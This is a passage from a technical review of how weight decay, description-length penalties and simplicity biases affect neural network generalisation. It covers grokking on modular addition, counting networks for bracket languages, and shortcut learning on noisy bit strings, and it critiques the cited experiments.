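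The values of λ differ so much mainly because the optimisers use them differently. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.001, AdamW's decay removes a millionth of each weight per step, or 1.5% over 15,000 steps. With λ = 1, it would halve the weights in about 700 steps if nothing opposed it. Adam rescales an L2 penalty, so even a weak penalty can produce a large step once the network fits the data and the loss gradient becomes very small.

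### How the delay depends on weight decay

The theory of Pracher and colleagues explains why the delay should depend on λ. They consider squared loss with an L2 penalty, and split the target into components. Each component has a strength Λ, which measures how strongly the network's current features respond to it. While those features stay fixed, the penalty leaves a share of each component unlearned:

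mλ / (Λ + mλ)

Here m is the number of weight layers. With m = 2 and λ = 0.01, this share is 2% for a component with Λ = 1 and 67% for one with Λ = 0.01. The network can still classify every training pair correctly, because the right answer only needs the highest score. But the remaining error keeps producing a gradient, which strengthens the features the task needs. This takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ), so it should take ten times as long with a tenth of the decay. If λ is too large, the features cannot become strong enough for the network to generalise, and at still larger values the network cannot fit the data.

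They tested this with 7,560 small ReLU networks on addition modulo 23, across 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ. In the runs that generalised, the time test accuracy took to reach 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). A grid of 1,890 transformers gave a similar result, although the theory does not strictly apply to them. The researchers fitted their predicted boundaries between memorising, generalising and failing to the same grid, so the agreement supports the shapes of those boundaries but not the quantities behind them. They also note that some models with fixed features have the same timing, so the timing alone cannot show that features are growing. In a separate run, however, periodic patterns in the features became sharper after training accuracy had levelled off.

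Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a weaker dependence on λ. The study covers 384 combinations of task, width, data fraction, learning rate and decay, all with AdamW. Each had one run of up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 generalised, and Kataria fitted a formula to the time T they took:

T ∝ λ^(−0.64) η^(−0.50) F^(−2.04) H^(−0.27)

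Here F is the fraction of the pairs used for training and H is the width. According to this formula, ten times as much weight decay cuts the time the network takes to generalise by a factor of about 4.4. Doubling the training data cuts it by a factor of about 4.1, and doubling the width by a factor of only 1.2.

The formula leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised by the time limit. Most of these had weak decay, so leaving them out probably makes the effect of λ look smaller than it is. Manir and Rupa's SGD runs are closer to the theory. Their average delay fell from 220,000 steps at λ = 0.0001 to about 25,000 at λ = 0.001, which gives an exponent of about −0.94. Their AdamW runs did not follow any clear power law.

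Kataria also reports a boundary near λ = 1. Almost every run with λ ≥ 1 generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorising solution is stable below this boundary, so longer training would not lead to generalisation. The experiment cannot establish this, since it tested only four values of λ and stopped at 150,000 steps. If networks take longer to generalise as λ shrinks, the step limit alone would produce such a boundary.

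### What happens to the weight norm

The weights usually shrink during the delay between first fitting the data and generalising. Kataria tracked 20 runs, and in all 14 that had an appreciable delay, the weight norm was lower at the end of the delay than at the start. The median ratio of the end norm to the start norm was 0.42. How fast the norm fell predicted when a network would generalise, but its value at the start of the delay did not.

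Manir and Rupa suggest that networks generalise once their norm falls to a particular level. Five networks of the same width, each run once, generalised at root-mean-square weights between 0.016 and 0.025. A ReLU network generalised at nearly the same level as a GELU network with twice its weight decay, but took 6.9 times as long. With equal decay, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long.

Weight decay does not always lead a network to learn the rule. Sager and colleagues kept the same L2 penalty but replaced the ordinary gradient with other training signals, such as the one from feedback alignment, which sends the error backwards through fixed random weights. These networks memorised their training pairs and never generalised. Sager and colleagues suggest that weight decay normally removes weight that has no effect on the training outputs, but that a signal that isn't a true gradient can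 keep adding it back.

Among 27 networks that had memorised their training data but got no unseen pairs right, those that later generalised had an estimated removable weight of at most 22, and those that never generalised had at least 28. In another experiment, networks with a very weak penalty had a value of about 31 at the same stage and still generalised, so a threshold between 22 and 28 is not universal.

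### Choosing between algebraic solutions

Modular addition has many exact solutions besides the lookup table, and weight decay also affects which of these a network learns. Tian's Fourier solutions use groups of hidden units, each handling one frequency. By the formula above, a group of four units has a penalty of about 9.5, and an unadjusted group of six about 10.9. The group of six works on its own, but a group of four leaves an error that at least one suitably adjusted group of six has to cancel.

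Tian trained networks with 512 hidden units on 90% of the pairs modulo 23, 71 and 127. Nearly all the frequency groups that emerged had four or six units, and about 95% of these matched the algebraic constructions. Stronger weight decay shifted the networks towards smaller groups, but when it was too strong, all the weights fell to zero.

Tian also proves that some larger solutions connect to smaller ones by a path along which the loss stays at zero, so weight decay can simplify the network without first making its answers worse. The proof covers larger solutions that are algebraic products of a smaller solution and another factor. It does not show that such a path leads from the lookup table to a smaller solution, so it does not fully explain grokking.

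The form of the penalty can change how many units a network uses to compute the same Fourier solution. In Sager and colleagues' networks, Adam with an L2 penalty concentrated the solution in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first layer, and about 84 units were almost unused. When a unit's loss gradient is small compared with its penalty, Adam's rescaled step mostly shrinks the unit's weights. Making the gradients equally large for every unit spread the solution over the equivalent of 254 units, though test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. AdamW spread the solution over most of the layer without equalised gradients.

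The concentrated networks then learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, while the more evenly spread ones took 1,540, largely because the concentrated networks had spare units to use. But the more evenly spread networks kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted units at random.

### Generalising without weight decay

Some networks generalise without weight decay, and their weights may even grow. Singh and colleagues first trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 until it generalised. They then used it as a teacher for a second network, which learned addition modulo 107 partly from the teacher's probabilities for each answer, a method known as distillation. Without weight decay, the second network generalised from only 20% of the pairs, while its weight norm rose.

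They conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights are essential. The experiment shows that a network can learn the rule while its weight norm rises. But the teacher had already learned a very similar rule, so its probabilities gave the second network information that the training labels did not. Without a teacher or weight decay, their networks did not generalise from 30% of the pairs in 15,000 iterations. The result therefore does not show that a network would find the rule by itself.

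Weight decay may also help by preventing rounding errors. After a network has fitted its data, it can keep lowering the classification loss by making all its scores larger. Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, where adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct score leads by about 17, the computed loss can be exactly zero, and the example stops contributing properly to training. Prieto and co-workers argued in 2025 that this rounding stops learning before the network finds the rule, and that weight decay helps by keeping the scores small. They found that networks could generalise without regularisation if the loss was modified to avoid the problem.

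Singh and colleagues also used that modified loss, so rounding probably does not explain why their networks failed without a teacher. Rounding also cannot explain the delay in Pracher and colleagues' networks, because they used squared loss, which does not keep pushing the scores up.

A third group of explanations concerns the network's internal representation. Kumar and co-workers produced grokking in a small regression problem using plain gradient descent without weight decay. They proposed that the network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and only later learns better ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) found a less sudden change in networks trained on modular addition, the composition of permutations, and sparse parity. The researchers separated each network's final layer from the earlier layers and measured how easily a linear classifier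 could tell the classes apart from the earlier layers' output.

The representation improved throughout training. Measured on test inputs, about 5% to 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy started to rise. Meanwhile, the final layer was adapting mainly to the training examples. Test accuracy rose once the representation was good enough for the final layer to work on new inputs too.

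Chou and colleagues also question whether every reported case of grokking involves the same process. One well-known example, with handwritten digits, used only 1,000 training images and starting weights more than four times larger than usual. The representation got worse early in training, and the delay before generalisation disappeared when Chou and colleagues used a standard setup. They attribute the delay to the unusual training method.

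These accounts explain different parts of the evidence. The efficiency account explains why the outcome depends on the amount of data and why a network can return to memorising. Numerical precision explains how training with a classification loss can stall without weight decay. The representation accounts explain why progress begins before test accuracy rises and how grokking can occur without weight decay. Pracher and colleagues combine parts of these views: in their theory, the error left by weight decay makes the features grow. The experiments on modular addition with ordinary labels support the claim that weight decay has a large practical effect, but not the claim that grokking always requires it.

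### Answering from the prompt or from stored weights

A transformer can answer a question by using examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or by recalling what its weights store (in-weights learning). Aaditya Singh, Stephanie Chan and co-workers compared the two in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023).

The transformer received a series of labelled handwritten characters, followed by one character that it had to label. In training, each kind of character always had the same label, and the prompt included a labelled example of the same kind as the final character. The network could therefore copy the label from the prompt or remember it. The researchers used two tests to tell these strategies apart. In the first, they gave the characters new labels in the prompt, so remembered labels were useless. In the second, they left out the matching example,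 so the network had to rely on labels stored in its weights.

Without a penalty, the network first learned to use the prompt and later lost this ability, even though its training loss kept falling. This is the reverse of grokking, because the network learned a general procedure first and then replaced it with stored answers. With an L2 penalty, the network kept using the prompt, even when the penalty applied only to the MLP layers, the fully connected layers that follow each attention layer. This didn't work if the penalty was too strong.

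A possible reason is that copying labels from the prompt is more efficient than remembering them. Copying takes the same weights however many kinds of character there are, while remembering takes more weights for each new kind. The effect of penalising the MLP layers fits this explanation if those layers store most of the labels. Whether the penalty helps depends on whether the designer wants the network to follow new labels in the prompt or remember the old ones.

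Later theories explain the loss of in-context learning without relying on weight size. Bryan Chan and co-workers (2024) analysed a model that chooses between a predictor based on the prompt and one based on stored information. The prompt is more useful while the network has trained on few examples of a class, but the stored information becomes more accurate as training continues. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) attributed the change to two largely independent parts of the network learning at different speeds.

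In 2025, Aaditya Singh and co-workers found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning still relies partly on context. The network recalls the label from its weights, but it needs that label to appear somewhere in the prompt. This strategy and in-context learning share some components, and learning one can help the other develop. A penalty on those components could therefore affect both strategies, which complicates any explanation that gives each a separate weight norm.

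## Exact solutions that ordinary penalties move a network away from

Weight decay helps networks learn modular addition because computing the rule takes smaller weights than storing a lookup table. For counting, the exact solution may need larger weights than an approximate one, or weights at precise values that any penalty disturbs.

When a network trained from random weights fails to learn the rule, the cause could be the optimiser or the objective (the training loss plus any penalty). The hand-built network test helps to separate the two. The experimenter sets the weights so that the network computes the intended solution exactly, trains it from there, and checks whether it keeps the solution. If a network that gets the rule wrong has a lower objective value than the exact solution, a better optimiser will not help. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural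 Networks* (Abudy, 2025) proposes this test as a general way to compare objectives. Training with a good objective should keep the exact solution or replace it with one that is at least as good.

Most of these tests use strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab and aaabbb. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. To predict where the string ends, it has to count the a's and then count down with each b. A recurrent network can do this because it carries numbers from one step to the next. The same counter can recognise Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of a single type.

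### Counting with one ReLU unit

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, found the exact conditions under which a single recurrent ReLU unit can count. The unit stores a number h, which starts at 0 and changes with each bracket:

opening bracket: h ← max(0, Uh + a)

closing bracket: h ← max(0, Uh + b)

The network accepts a string if h ends at 0. Since h cannot go below zero, the unit ignores surplus closing brackets. They prove that it counts exactly, apart from this, if and only if

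a > 0, b = −a and U = 1

A single opening bracket has to leave h above zero, so a must be positive. If U is below 1, the effect of earlier brackets on h shrinks with each step, and if U is above 1, it grows, so either way the unit gets some long string wrong. With U = 1, any difference in size between a and b adds up until it changes an answer.

None of these weights has to be large, but U has to be exactly 1. With a = 1, b = −1 and U = 0.99, the unit accepts eleven opening brackets followed by only ten closing ones. With U = 0.9999, it first makes this mistake at 101 opening brackets. In Apte's example of a single weight, a weak L2 penalty (λ = 0.01) is enough to move the weight from 1 to 0.99.

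Training can break the counter even without a penalty. El-Naggar and colleagues started networks at the exact weights and trained them on 10,000 bracket strings of up to 50 symbols. With cross-entropy loss and no trainable threshold in the ReLU, the trained networks still got every training string right, but only 2.9% of 1,000-symbol strings. The exact network got all the 1,000-symbol strings right. When the researchers varied the weights slightly around the exact values, the lowest loss was not at those values.

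Part of this may come from how the network converts its count into an output. When the counter is at zero, the exact network outputs 0.38 where the label is 0. This counts as correct because it is below the threshold of 0.5, but changing the weights can still reduce the loss.

*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) gives two similar conditions for a linear unit, and trained networks generally did not meet these either.

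### An LSTM with weights of 127

An LSTM is a recurrent network that controls its memory with gates. Each memory value c changes by

c ← f·c + i·g

where the forget gate f and the input gate i are sigmoids, and g is a tanh. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed how this can count. Both gates stay at 1, while g is +1 for each a and −1 for each b.

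A sigmoid approaches 1 as its input grows but never reaches it. With an input of 5, the forget gate is 0.9933, so the memory loses about half of a stored number over 100 steps. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, found that standard training does not saturate the gates enough, and that trained LSTMs miscount on strings much longer than those in training.

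Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an exact LSTM with three hidden units. Its gates use weights of 127 and 254, which are large enough that a computer rounds the sigmoid outputs to 1.

Near-certain predictions also need fairly large weights, as they do in modular addition. The correct symbol's score must exceed the others by about 10 for its probability to reach 0.9999. The hand-built network gives each impossible symbol a probability of about 0.00006, so more training can still reduce its loss slightly.

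Lan and colleagues then trained networks of the same shape in 3,360 configurations, varying the penalty, dropout, early stopping, starting weights and amount of data. The network with the lowest loss on held-out strings used early stopping and no penalty, and had trained on 1,000 strings with n up to 21. In tests up to n = 1,500, it first failed at n = 73, where its count ran down too soon and it began to accept strings with one b missing. Over the whole test, it predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly.

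This error was very unlikely to show up in the training data. Each step in generating a string had a 0.7 chance of adding another a–b pair, so a string with n of 73 or more had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². The exact and trained networks both had a cross-entropy of 0.358, so whichever had the smaller penalty had the lower total loss. With λ = 1, the lowest L2-penalised loss was about 372,000 near the exact network and 420 near the trained one. The trained network also had the lower loss under L1. Without a penalty, another trained network had a cross-entropy of 0.357 and was less accurate on long strings than the best one.

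One weakness of these comparisons is that weights of 127 are larger than necessary. In single precision, an input of about 17 is enough to make the computed gate equal to 1. Using 17 instead of 127 throughout would reduce the sum of squares to roughly 8,000, which is still about twenty times the trained network's.

Second, the penalties were far too strong. Lan and colleagues tried only λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A network with all its weights at zero gives each symbol a probability of one third, so its cross-entropy is about 1.1 and its penalty is zero. Even at λ = 0.1, the trained network's loss was about 17 with L1 and 42 with L2, so under both penalties this useless all-zero network had a lower loss than either the trained network or the exact one. A weaker penalty would still give the trained network a lower loss than this particular exact one, because their cross-entropies are practically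 equal. But the experiment does not show how far a well-chosen penalty would move the exact network.

Lan and colleagues also mapped the objective along two random directions from the exact weights in a 108-dimensional space. The lowest L2 point on this map still scored 99.87% on the test, so the nearby alternatives for L2 were only slightly worse than the exact solution. With L1, the lowest point scored 100% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1.

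### Measuring a network in bits

Lan and colleagues' alternative is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which chooses the network H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to encode the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. A symbol the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so |D:H| is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the data.

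They write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for its sign. To write a whole number, they put down as many ones as it has binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. The number 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 11010, while 5 is 101 and becomes 1110101. The weight +2/5 is therefore

1 11010 1110101

which takes 13 bits. The table compares this code with the L2 penalty for several weights.

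| Weight | Square of the weight | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2/5 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 1/10 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 1117/50,000 | 0.0005 | 57 |

The last weight has the smallest square but takes the most bits, because a small number can have many digits, each of which can store information. Abudy gives the extreme example of storing the whole text of *War and Peace* as bits after the decimal point of a single weight. The L2 penalty on that weight would still be small, because the weight is less than 1.

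Real computers store each weight with a limited number of digits, although a network could spread the text over many weights. Lan and colleagues accept that gradient descent would probably not find such precisely tuned weights. At a fixed precision, the size of the weights limits how much information they can hold. Musat proves that, for looped transformers and a suitably chosen λ, the best penalised network compresses the data almost as well as the best MDL solution. This result holds only as the task becomes infinitely complex, so it does not apply to a counter with 108 weights.

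The exact LSTM had an MDL score of about 3,920 bits, compared with 5,880 for the trained one. It also had the lowest score on the MDL map of its surroundings. The second result is weak evidence, because a random step turns zeros and whole numbers into fractions that take more bits to encode, which gives any network with round weights an advantage over its neighbours.

Since the two networks fit the data equally well, the exact one scores better almost entirely because its weights are round. A network with a better score need not count correctly. If the counter's forget gate had a weight of 7 instead of 127, the encoding would be eight bits shorter. The gate would be 0.9991, so the count would leak, and the network would first fail at about n = 26. On 950 training strings with n up to 21, the leak would add well under one bit to |D:H|. A weight large enough to saturate the gate takes at least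 four bits more than 7, so even an exact gate with a shorter encoding would score worse than the leaky one. Lan and colleagues thought it unlikely that a worse network would have a better MDL score, but by this calculation it is possible under their own encoding. With more data, including longer strings, the leak would add more to |D:H|.

### Six languages under genetic search

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to six languages. The languages aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 need only counters. Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, so the network needs a stack that records which type to close next. Arithmetic consists of nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), and Toy-English consists of sentences such as "dogs chase dogs dogs chase".

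MDL is not differentiable, because a tiny change to a weight can make the fraction that encodes it much longer. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The search started from the exact networks. One version could change the architecture as well as the weights, and the other could change only the weights and thresholds.

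The table shows how far, in per cent, each selected network's |D:H| on test strings was above the theoretical optimum. The first figure in each cell is the gap when the architecture could change, and the second is the gap when it was fixed. The networks in the last column had a limit on their encoding length instead of a weight penalty.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | Length limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
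| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Toy-English | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

When the architecture could change, MDL had the smallest gap on every language. On Dyck-2, its gap was 2.0%, compared with 21.3% for L2. But when the architecture was fixed, the L2 gaps on the three counting languages fell to 0.1%, 0.0% and 1.2%. Much of the original difference on those languages therefore came from units and connections that the search had added. Under L2, the aⁿbⁿ network had grown from 139 bits to 600.

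This weakens the general claim that ordinary penalties drive networks away from exact solutions. The claim is better supported for Dyck-2, Arithmetic and Toy-English, whose networks are larger and can memorise more. Their fixed-architecture gaps under L2 were still 11.2%, 5.1% and 39.3% respectively.

Even there, the penalty may not have been what moved the network away from the exact solution. With a fixed architecture, the gap on Dyck-2 and Arithmetic was smaller with L2 than with no weight penalty, and the gap on all three larger tasks was much smaller with L1. The selected networks also fitted the training data better than the exact ones. These penalties often reduced overfitting but mostly failed to prevent it.

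Some drift from the exact solution is expected with any finite sample. Suppose that strings stop growing with a probability of 0.3 at each step, but that in the sample they stop 30.8% of the time. Without a penalty, a network that predicts 0.308 has a lower loss than one that predicts the true 0.3, by about 0.7 bits over 1,000 strings. Lan and colleagues' encoding uses 15 bits for 3/10 and 33 bits for 77/250 (0.308), so MDL would favour 3/10. An L2 penalty would be almost the same for both.

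A small gap does not show whether the network has kept or lost the rule. Predicting 0.308 makes the network slightly worse at the task without affecting its ability to count, so a network with a small gap may still have the rule. But the test set contained all strings up to a certain length, weighted by their probability, so long strings had little effect on the gap. A network whose counting fails at n = 73 could therefore have almost no gap.

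The sizes of the larger gaps also depend on an arbitrary substitute for zero probabilities. Several networks gave a probability of zero to a symbol that occurred, which makes |D:H| infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so each one adds about 33 bits. The L2 network for Dyck-2 made this error, as did the MDL network for Toy-English when the architecture could change. Each result describes a single selected network, so the table does not show how much the gaps would vary between runs.

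MDL did not always keep the exact solution. When the architecture could change, it replaced the 579-bit network for Dyck-2 with a 327-bit network whose predictions were no longer exact. The new network needed about nine more bits to encode the training data, so the total fell by 243 bits. When only the weights could change, MDL shortened the Dyck-2 network to 490 bits and kept it exact. Abudy and colleagues also let the search use the original activation functions, which made it easier to keep or rebuild an exact solution.

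Training with MDL can also reach an exact solution without starting from one. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) trained networks that learned aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and addition, and proved that many of these networks are correct for inputs of any length. Their search failed on Dyck-2.

### Gradient descent from exact weights

Abudy and colleagues also tested gradient descent on the three counting languages, for which they had exact networks with differentiable activation functions. They could not include MDL in these tests. The table gives the test gap before and after training.

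| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The gaps are mostly small, but here networks trained with a penalty did worse than those trained without one. In most cases the penalties also worsened the fit to the training data. On Dyck-1, the training loss rose to 1.1% above the optimum with L1 and 1.2% with L2, but stayed at the optimum without a penalty. Overfitting cannot explain the higher training loss. The penalties were pulling the weights away from values that fitted both the training and the test data. A weaker penalty should pull them less far, so the result depends on the penalty's strength.

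The experiment gives little evidence about how gradient descent would behave with an MDL objective. Even without a penalty, training raised the approximate encoding length of the aⁿbⁿ network from 274 bits to 5,524, because small steps turn weights that are simple fractions into complicated ones. A description-length penalty for gradient descent therefore needs a code that does not count every small weight change as new information.

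### Description lengths that gradient descent can use

Ollivier and Blier found in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that variational codes, which describe each weight by a range of likely values, compressed deep networks poorly. Incremental codes did much better. With these, the network predicts the data a little at a time and is retrained along the way, and the code length is the total number of bits needed to encode the data using those predictions.

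An incremental code does not include the weights, but its total length grows with the errors the network makes while it is still learning. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra length, compared with encoding the data using the trained network, is at least a description length of the weights plus a correction term. The training method determines that description length, so nobody has to choose a code for fractions. The theorem gives a way to measure a trained network's complexity, but not a penalty to train with.

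Other researchers have built penalties that gradient descent can minimise. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains networks whose connections are adjustable functions built from simpler terms. Each term has a probability of being switched on, and the penalty is based on the sum of these probabilities, so it changes smoothly. The paper describes the penalty as motivated by minimum description length (MDL), but not as a complete description-length code.

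In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) develop a fuller code for transformers. This code is also variational, but groups of weights share a set of values that training can adjust. A weight takes few bits to encode if it lies close to one of these values, or if its exact size does not matter. They prove that, as the transformer's size limits increase, the best solution under a code of this kind compresses any dataset as well as the shortest program would, up to a constant. As with Kolmogorov complexity, that constant can matter for small tasks.

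Shaw and colleagues also ran a version of the hand-built network test on parity. They set the weights to the exact solution with a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. Starting from these weights, the model took about 870 bits and got every string right, including strings longer than those in training. Another model, trained with the same objective from random weights, fitted the training data but took 2.8 million bits and got only 60.4% of the longer strings right. Ordinary training reached 56.4%.

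This objective clearly favoured the exact solution, but gradient descent did not find it. To see why, Shaw and colleagues trained a small network to copy its input, and the same problem appeared. In the hand-built solution, the weights cluster tightly around several shared values, so they have a short description. When training started from random weights, the shared values merged into a single broad cluster, and the description remained much longer than that of the hand-built solution.

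## When a simpler wrong function fits almost as well

In the counting experiments, the training data came from an exact rule, and only very long strings could expose a network that counted wrongly. Many datasets also contain an easier pattern, which researchers call a shortcut, that gives the right answer for most examples. A network that learns the shortcut can score well on the training data and on similar test data, but fail when the pattern no longer holds.

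### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature, meaning anything about the input that a network could use. Its predictivity is the share of training examples for which the feature alone gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. For example, image networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people go by shape. Texture is usually reliable, but it can mislead a network about a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's.

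Availability has no agreed formula, so experimenters vary something that should affect it, such as the strength of the feature's signal in the input. Hermann and colleagues encoded two features in 100 input numbers. The intended feature was 90% predictive. When the shortcut was 85% predictive but its signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and much smaller in networks without a nonlinear activation function.

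*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported an earlier and more extreme case. The researchers trained networks on data in which a single threshold on one simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other features determined the label perfectly, but its positive and negative values alternated in seven bands, so reading it took several thresholds. The trained networks were right on about 95% of new examples. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature between examples, because the networks made no use of the banded features.

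The networks could learn the banded features, since the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. With the simple feature present, training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so the networks had fitted most of the examples that the simple feature alone would misclassify, probably by memorising them. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem. In related experiments, networks trained with an L2 penalty or dropout also relied on the simplest feature.

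### Training on inputs with flipped bits

Errors in the inputs can make a wrong function fit the training data better than the target does. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) label random bit strings with the target function, then flip each bit with probability p. They train the network on the corrupted strings with the original labels and test it on clean strings.

The best predictor for the corrupted data outputs the more probable label, based on every original string that could have become its input. Suppose the target is x₁ AND x₂ and p = 0.3. The label is 1 only if the original string was 11.

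| Corrupted string | Chance that the original was 11 | AND | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 49% | 1 | 0 |

Always answering 0 is right 75% of the time on corrupted strings, while AND is right 74.5%. This constant function has a sensitivity of 0, meaning no single-bit change alters its output, and AND has a sensitivity of 1. A network that minimises its error on the corrupted data therefore learns a simpler function than the target and gets the clean string 11 wrong.

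Parity does not have this problem, because the parity of the corrupted string is the best guess when p is below ½. An odd number of flips among the relevant bits reverses the answer, an even number leaves it unchanged, and an even number is more likely. A majority vote over an odd number of bits is also its own best predictor.

Transformers could learn both majority votes and parities from corrupted strings. With 2,000 training examples and modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs on majority votes of three or five bits out of 20 to 50. The parity of four bits out of 20 was harder to learn, and many runs failed with either architecture, but the transformers succeeded more often. Flipping 10% of the bits reverses this parity in about 30% of examples, so the task is a version of the noisy parity problem.

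Peters and colleagues then tried 3,200 random functions, each of which depended on a few of ten bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted strings but usually failed on clean ones. They succeeded only when the target was almost the same as the best predictor for corrupted data. That predictor was never more sensitive than the target in this sample, although exceptions exist. For a random function of many bits n, its average sensitivity is approximately

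(n/π) arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

With p = 0.2 this is 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the target.

Any learner that minimises its error on the corrupted data would learn the wrong function, even without a simplicity bias. Peters and colleagues note that noise can act as a regulariser. In linear regression, for instance, noisy inputs shrink the fitted slope, much as an L2 penalty does.

### A trap for transformers

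To test the role of the simplicity bias, Peters and colleagues looked for a target that fits the corrupted data almost as well as the best predictor but is more sensitive. They chose a function that depends on eight of the 14 bits and equals 1 when three or four of those eight are ones. With p = 0.2, a corrupted string with two ones among these eight bits had three or four originally with a probability of 51.8%, so the best predictor outputs 1 for these strings too. The formulas above give the following comparison.

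| | Target | Best predictor for corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of ones with output 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Accuracy on corrupted strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |
| Sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The two functions fit the data almost equally well. Of 10,000 training examples, about 1,090 have two ones in the relevant positions, and on average 566 of those have the label 1 and 528 have the label 0. The transformers nevertheless moved towards the less sensitive function. The LSTMs learned neither function, because they memorised the training examples.

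Peters and colleagues then trained transformers with the loss

L − λ · I

where I is an estimate of the sensitivity of the network's function. With λ = 1, the transformers could escape the trap and learn the target, but only a narrow range of λ worked. The paper's abstract describes the extra term as a penalty on high sensitivity. The minus sign makes it a penalty on low sensitivity, which is what the experiment needs, since penalising high sensitivity would push the network further into the trap.

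The extra term can help because the two functions have nearly the same error but quite different sensitivities. If L were the error rate, any λ above about 0.004 would rank the target ahead of the best predictor. A very large λ would favour functions whose output changes with almost every flipped bit, whatever the data.

Even with a well-chosen λ, another function is better overall than the target. It agrees with the target except on strings with two ones, where it returns the parity of the six irrelevant bits. It fits the corrupted data slightly better than the target and has a higher sensitivity, 3.7. Transformers probably avoid it because parities are hard to learn. If so, the extra term works only in combination with their simplicity bias.

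The term did not help when the best predictor fitted the corrupted data much better than the target did. Peters and colleagues tried it on a majority vote of four bits out of 30, where ties make the output 1 more often than 0. With p = 0.32, the transformers typically failed at many values of λ.

### Transformers and MLPs on noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary fully connected networks. Each feature is the parity of half the bits in a d-bit block, and the input does not indicate which half. A longer block makes the feature less available. Paren lowers a feature's predictivity by reversing some of the labels without changing the input bits.

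When many labels disagreed with the parity, transformers were more likely than MLPs to learn it, and MLPs often memorised the training examples instead. MLPs did better on long blocks with little noise, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. Without noise, MLPs trained for 10,000 steps reliably learned the parity of 16-bit blocks from 8,000 examples and of 22-bit blocks from 80,000.

More data could make transformers worse if the number of training steps stayed the same. On 18-bit blocks, they reached 76% test accuracy with 8,000 examples but only 50% with 80,000, and they had not fitted the larger training set either. When they trained on the 80,000 examples for 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, they got every test example right. Some of the transformers' apparent failures on complex features may therefore come from stopping training too early.

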